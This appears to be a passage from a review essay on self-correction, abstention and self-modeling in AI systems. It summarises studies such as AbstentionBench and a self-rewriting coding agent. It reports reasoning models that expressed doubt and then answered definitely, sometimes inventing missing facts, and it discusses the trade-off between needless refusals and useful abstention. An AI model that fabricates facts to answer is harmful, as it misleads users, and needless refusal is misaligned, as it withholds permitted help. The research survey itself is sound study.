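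Outside feedback can also spoil right answers. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), feedback from arithmetic checks fixed 5 of 76 wrong answers but spoiled 3 of 124 right ones. A more selective version fixed only one and spoiled none. Yen and colleagues found that some revisions addressed every point in the feedback but still failed because they broke a requirement the earlier answer had met.

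False feedback does much more damage. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was told its answers were wrong whether they were or not. It abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. By the inequality above, feedback with those effects would help only if about a fifth or fewer of the answers were right at first. The model seems to have treated the feedback as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence that the answer might be wrong.

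*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often correct an error in someone else's text but leave the same error in their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and says that adding the word "Wait" to the model's output reduced it by 89.3%. Since "Wait" doesn't identify the error, the models could apparently already fix many of these errors and needed only a cue to recheck their output, much as a crude alarm was enough to start the six-legged robot's search for a new gait.

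These experiments measure recovery from errors, many of which researchers planted. Models can also recover without a cue. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), even models without special training in reasoning recovered from errors that researchers had inserted into their reasoning.

### The same number of attempts

Instead of reviewing an answer, a model could use the same computation to produce another one. In the 2023 experiments, Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions to maths problems. With nine responses, this debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

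Later work on small models had similar results. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models did better by starting over than by repairing their failed programs. In Yen and colleagues' table, independent attempts also did as well as unaided revision.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception on programming tasks. When Yen and colleagues told it only that its code had failed, its success rate was 17 to 26 percentage points higher than with the same number of independent attempts. The message didn't identify the fault, so Sonnet must have made good use of its earlier code. Two weaker models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, gained almost nothing from the same message. This is good evidence that a capable model can fix its code when told only that it failed. It isn't evidence of privileged access, since another model could have read the same code. Sonnet also had more text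 to work from when revising than in the independent attempts.

Some agents have separate modules for metacognition. *CoT2-Meta* (2026) describes a controller that tracks several lines of reasoning and decides which to extend, repair or abandon. Under a fixed maximum budget, removing the part that abandons weak lines lowered accuracy and raised average use from 5,280 to 9,850 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The module therefore improved both accuracy and efficiency, at least on ordinary reasoning tests. However, accuracy fell most without the ability to explore several lines at once, which needs no self-model.

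Other ablations are harder to interpret because removing a component can also change how much computing a system uses. Removing a "watcher" that monitors the other components lowered the scores of *Fat-Cat* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, by an average of 7.3 points on two tests. Unless both versions use the same amount of computing, a drop like this could come from losing either the watcher's judgement or its extra computing. Differences in computing can be large and go in either direction. For example, *MetaShare* (2026), which lets agents share records of their failures, used between 0.6 and 2.4 times as many tokens as the system it was compared with.

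### Finding a cause and fixing it

Detecting an error and correcting it are separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer simple mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to correct.

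*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tests whether a diagnosis leads to the right repair. Part of the study uses logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. A reasoning model reads the record of one randomly chosen failed task and proposes an improvement for a coding agent to make. If the diagnosis guides the change, the new version should solve that task more often than the other tasks its predecessor failed.

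Over 145 changes, the new versions solved the chosen task no more often than the other failed tasks (8.3% versus 11.6% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance). In the main run on one set of software problems, a typical change repaired about seven tasks and broke about six.

The agent's scores rose anyway, because the system favours its better versions when choosing which to develop further. In simulated runs with random changes that had no effect on average, the median best score was 0.51, against 0.50 in the real run. Selection alone could therefore account for the improvement, though this doesn't prove that diagnosis contributed nothing. The proposals were meant to be general, and a change that removed a cause common to every failure would help all the failed tasks equally.

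In He's controlled experiments, small models revised their own instructions. Qwen3-4B repaired a failure 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. Repairing the failure did not reliably improve results on new questions. Those results improved mainly when the failure had an identifiable cause the model could fix, such as a false rule the researcher had planted or a fault in how the agent used a tool. This is close to what the classical record predicts, although He measured accuracy on new questions rather than recovery after a change. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a similar gap between repair and generalization in household, shopping and web tasks.

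### Declining to answer

A language model that cannot fill a gap in its knowledge can still decline to answer or ask for more information. At least one of these options is almost always available, so a lack of suitable repairs should not prevent self-knowledge from making the model more reliable.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact.

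*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but did not act on them. In the metacognitive loop's terms, the models completed the "note" step but not the "guide" step. More self-knowledge might not help a model that doesn't act on what it already has. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, an instruction describing when to abstain did help, without causing many more needless refusals.

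Newer models still have this problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested robot planners on instructions they should have questioned, such as requests involving an object that wasn't there. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% to 39.0%, and GPT 5.4 abstained less when it reasoned for longer.

A model can abstain often but on the wrong questions, so counting refusals isn't enough to measure self-knowledge. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain, and then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. With the right answer present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

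Astra abstained on 63% of questions whose options included the right answer and about 74% of those whose options didn't. The benchmark counts all abstentions in the first group as errors, which is too harsh because a model that doesn't know the answer may be right to abstain. Astra also had the best combined score, 54.1%, for answering correctly and abstaining when no option was right.

*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. One example could hardly teach a model much about the limits of its knowledge, so the training may instead have changed how uncertain it must be before it abstains. Lowering that threshold would produce more refusals, both useful and needless. That trade can be worthwhile for agents. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites work by Bonagiri and colleagues in which telling tool-using agents to stop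 when uncertain made them substantially safer, with little loss of helpfulness.

In most of these experiments, the question or instruction was faulty from the start, so the results show whether a model avoids a bad answer but not whether it recovers after a change.

### Training a network to predict itself

A more direct test is to teach a system about itself and see whether it performs better. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify images or film reviews while also predicting some of their own activations. Training minimised

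Total error = a × classification error + b × self-prediction error

where a and b set the importance of each task. A network can reduce the second error by becoming easier to predict, and the networks did become simpler by two measures. But accuracy on handwritten digits did not improve, and the smallest networks learned the digits badly when self-prediction had too much weight.

Simpler networks might handle unfamiliar input better, but the researchers measured only the networks' complexity and their accuracy on ordinary test data. They also compared the self-predicting networks only with networks that had no second task, so a different second task might have simplified the networks just as much.

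A successor, *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), has networks intervene on themselves and learn from how the interventions change their functioning. The four-legged robot worked out its own shape in a similar way, but these networks model their internal workings instead of a body. The resulting network can predict itself, but this doesn't establish whether it would also recover better from damage.

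The best evidence for trained self-evaluation in language models comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which trained a model to write mathematical proofs. It also trained a verifier to find faults in proofs, and added a check for faults that the verifier had invented. It then rewarded the model for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before finishing. The model performed strongly in competition mathematics. The added check addresses the false alarms that did so much damage in *MatSciBench*. But the training also gave the model a great deal of practice at mathematics, so we can't tell from its success how much the self-evaluation contributed.

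Kang and colleagues separated the two effects in a simpler case. They trained two models on worked solutions cut off at different points, from the first appearance of the right answer to the sixth, and kept the total amount of text equal. Training on the longest solutions raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that, and later corrections for only 0.3. Studying many examples of checking an answer mainly taught the models how to solve the problem.

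### Predictions still to test

Apparently no one has published a study that trains a current language model to predict its own success and then measures how quickly it recovers from an unannounced change. An experimenter could train one copy of a model to predict its own results and another copy to predict a different model's results, using the same number of examples. The experimenter would then give both copies the same broken tools and the same token budget. Equal budgets are practical in such tests, since *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) used them to compare several recovery methods, including self-reflection, under tool failures.

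The prediction that monitoring helps more as changes get larger also needs a proper test. *When Tools Fail* compares kinds of failure but doesn't rank them by size, as was done for the changes in the grid world. If outsiders chose the failures after training ended, the same experiment could also show whether learned self-knowledge covers problems that nobody foresaw.

The wrong-trace test suggested for MIDCA would also suit language models. An experimenter could replace a model's assessment of its own progress with one from a different run, then see whether the model recovered equally well.
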